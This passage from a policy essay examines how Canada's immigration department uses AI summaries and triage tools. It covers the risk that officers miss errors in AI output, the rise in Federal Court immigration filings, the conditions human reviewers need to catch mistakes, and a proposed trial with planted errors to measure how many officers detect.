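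Adé's lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Adé could contest the mistake because the letter repeated the invented duties. If the model had left out a genuine duty instead, the letter might have said only that her experience was insufficient, and she would have had no reason to suspect a faulty summary. The refugee claimant with the missing doctor's report would face the same problem, so the mistakes that come to light are probably not typical of the ones that reviewers miss.

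The department's descriptions of its practice are hard to reconcile. In its February briefing note, the department says that it does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", and a few lines later that it uses generative AI to create summaries. In April a senator asked whether AI mistakes could affect who gets a human review. The government's representative, Pierre Moreau, replied that AI sorts files and makes no final decisions, then said it was his understanding that "they are not triaging people", according to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026). But the department's published lists describe triage of applications in detail.

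### The department's AI strategy

IRCC released its first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in the same month as Adé's refusal. The strategy sorts uses of AI into three categories. "Everyday" uses are administrative tasks, which the department considers low risk. "Program" uses, which carry medium risk, inform operations by finding anomalies, matching data, or making assessments and recommending options. The department is only experimenting with the third category, which includes modelling how immigration will affect the economy, and has no current plans to adopt those uses because of their risk and complexity.

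The strategy says that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. It also promises to avoid systems whose logic nobody can explain, to audit systems regularly, and to validate AI-generated information "rigorously" against reliable sources. *Drawing the Line* (Bellissimo, 2026), an immigration lawyer's assessment, welcomes these commitments as a public benchmark for judging later changes. But it notes that no statute specific to AI in immigration decisions backs them up, and that independent audits remain limited and are not consistently public.

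The more immediate weakness is that the strategy lists creating summaries and triaging applications among the everyday tasks, which it describes as "not part of the decision-making process". If an officer decides from a summary, the summary affects the result as much as most evidence does. *Baker* held a junior officer's notes to the duty of impartiality for much the same reason, and the federal guide to the Directive counts eligibility summaries as part of the decision. Treating summaries as low risk gives managers little reason to spend money on checking them.

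Classifying each use by what the officer does with the output would easily fix this. A summary of a policy manual for a librarian could stay in the everyday category, but a summary of an applicant's job duties that an officer uses to decide whether she qualifies belongs at least with the program uses.

### The rise in Federal Court filings

More applicants are going to court, as would be expected if hurried officers were missing mistakes. The Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020, 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to The Canadian Press (2026). It received 6,600 in the first quarter of 2026, a slightly slower pace than in 2025. Most of these are not refugee cases.

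Some immigration lawyers blame the department's technology. Jacqueline Bonisteel told the news agency that officers spend less time on each file than they used to, and that they now write refusals in stock phrases, where they once showed some engagement with the evidence. Another lawyer, Andrew Koltun, described a refugee client who won in court because an officer had overlooked some of the evidence. A second officer then copied the first one's reasons and repeated the mistake, so the client had to sue again.

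The department denies that technology is driving the increase. Its spokesperson said that applications exceed the places available and that the department has been making record numbers of decisions, so more refusals and lawsuits would follow. Bonisteel accepts that rising demand and tighter immigration levels could explain part of it.

The totals can't settle this argument. Filings more than quadrupled, but that could also happen if officers refused four times as many people with the same care. The timing isn't much help either. Chinook was in use by 2018, well before the rise, and the department extended its visa sorting system worldwide in 2022, after the rise had begun. The judgments are also of limited use. In the Chinook cases discussed in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026), judges mostly examine the officer's reasons,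 not the tool's effect.

A better comparison would look at each type of application before and after it got a new tool, using the number of lawsuits per 1,000 refusals and the share of those lawsuits that succeed or that the government settles. If both figures rose sharply for the types with new tools and stayed flat for the others, the lawyers' explanation would look much stronger. The department and the court hold most of these records between them.

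Whatever the cause, the surge weakens judicial review as a safeguard because it leaves judges, like other human reviewers, with too little time. Koltun put the number of judges on the court at 44, which works out to more than 600 new immigration cases per judge in 2025.

### What reviewers need

The reviewers who did well had information that the machine lacked. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania could compare a wrong score with the caller's account, and the best bail judges seem to have known relevant facts that the algorithm did not have. Green and Chen's online workers had little information beyond the profile. An officer therefore first needs the original evidence and, where possible, the applicant's own explanation, because a fraud score of 91 would not reveal a brother's loan.

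Officers should also form a provisional view before they see the output. An officer who has read a refugee claimant's file and written down the three most important pieces of evidence will notice if the summary leaves one out, while one who starts with the summary may never look for it. Reading the file first takes up much of the time that the summary was supposed to save, so it makes sense for serious decisions but not for parking permits. A step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation, which *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* mentions, takes less time and provides part of the benefit.

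*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes several further conditions. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, and must train on cases where it is known to be wrong. They need to see the system's confidence level, what drove its output and where it tends to fail. Throughput targets must also not make overriding the system bad for a reviewer's career. Managers could easily overlook this last condition. If accepting a recommendation takes one minute, overriding it takes twenty, and the agency ranks its officers by files completed, then every override hurts the officer's record, however well trained the officer is.

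These recommendations conflict in one respect with the visa system, where officers never see the software's analysis and so can neither defer to it nor correct it. The department's approach suits a sorting tool that officers do not need in order to decide. But a prison scoring tool produces part of the case against the prisoner, and the warden has to explain any reliance on the score. The warden should therefore form a view of the file first and then see the tool's full analysis.

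### Matching the review to the stakes

An agency could vary some of these conditions according to how much the person stands to lose, but others are worth having whenever it claims that a human reviewed the output.

| Condition | Minor, reversible decision | Decision about liberty or return to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | Officer can open it | Officer reads the important documents before any summary |
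| Officer's own view | Not required first | Written down before the officer sees the output |
| Time | Enough to check the facts in dispute | Enough to read the file and question the person |
| Second reviewer | For a random sample | For every adverse decision |
| Authority to change the result | Full | Full |

Staff time is the main constraint on careful review. A prison service that makes 500 custody decisions a year could spend three hours reviewing each one, which would take 1,500 hours, less than one full-time official's work. Three hours on each of a million benefit decisions would require about 1,800 officials. Two minutes on each would require only about 20, but they would probably catch few mistakes. A benefits agency would do better to have them examine a sample properly, look into every complaint, and contact people before stopping their only income.

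A sliding scale can sensibly determine how much review a person gets, as long as it never sets the amount too low for the review to work. A two-minute glance at a machine's summary may correct no errors at all, rather than just fewer, and it still lets the agency say that an officer verified the content.

### A trial that would answer the question

Canada's immigration department could test fairly cheaply whether its officers catch the software's mistakes. It could take closed files in which the right answer is clear, add realistic errors to the software's output for some of them, and have officers decide them as if they were new. Because the files are closed, no applicant would be at risk. One group of officers would see the output first, a second would record a provisional view before seeing it, and a third would work without it. The department could also vary the time allowed.

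The researchers would have to count the correct outputs that officers rejected as well as the errors they caught, because an officer who rejected every output would catch every error. If officers catch half of the planted errors when they see the output first and 70% when they form their own view first, about 90 planted errors in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The researchers would need somewhat more than that in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

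The trial should run for months, with the errors spread far apart. Officers who expect an error in every fifth file will be more careful than officers who have just seen 200 good summaries in a row. The judges in Kentucky also changed how they used their tool over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing trials for this situation. The prison service could run a similar trial with its security scales, using old cases in which a score included someone else's escape attempt.

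For each tool in ordinary use, departments should also publish how often officers depart from the output, in which direction and for which groups, how long they spend on a file, and how often a fresh reviewer who has not seen the output reaches a different result. The fourth review of the Directive already proposed that departments record human overrides. If fresh reviewers disagreed with 2% of the refusals in one visa office and 15% in another, the department would know which office to investigate first, and the people refused by the second office would have evidence to show a judge.
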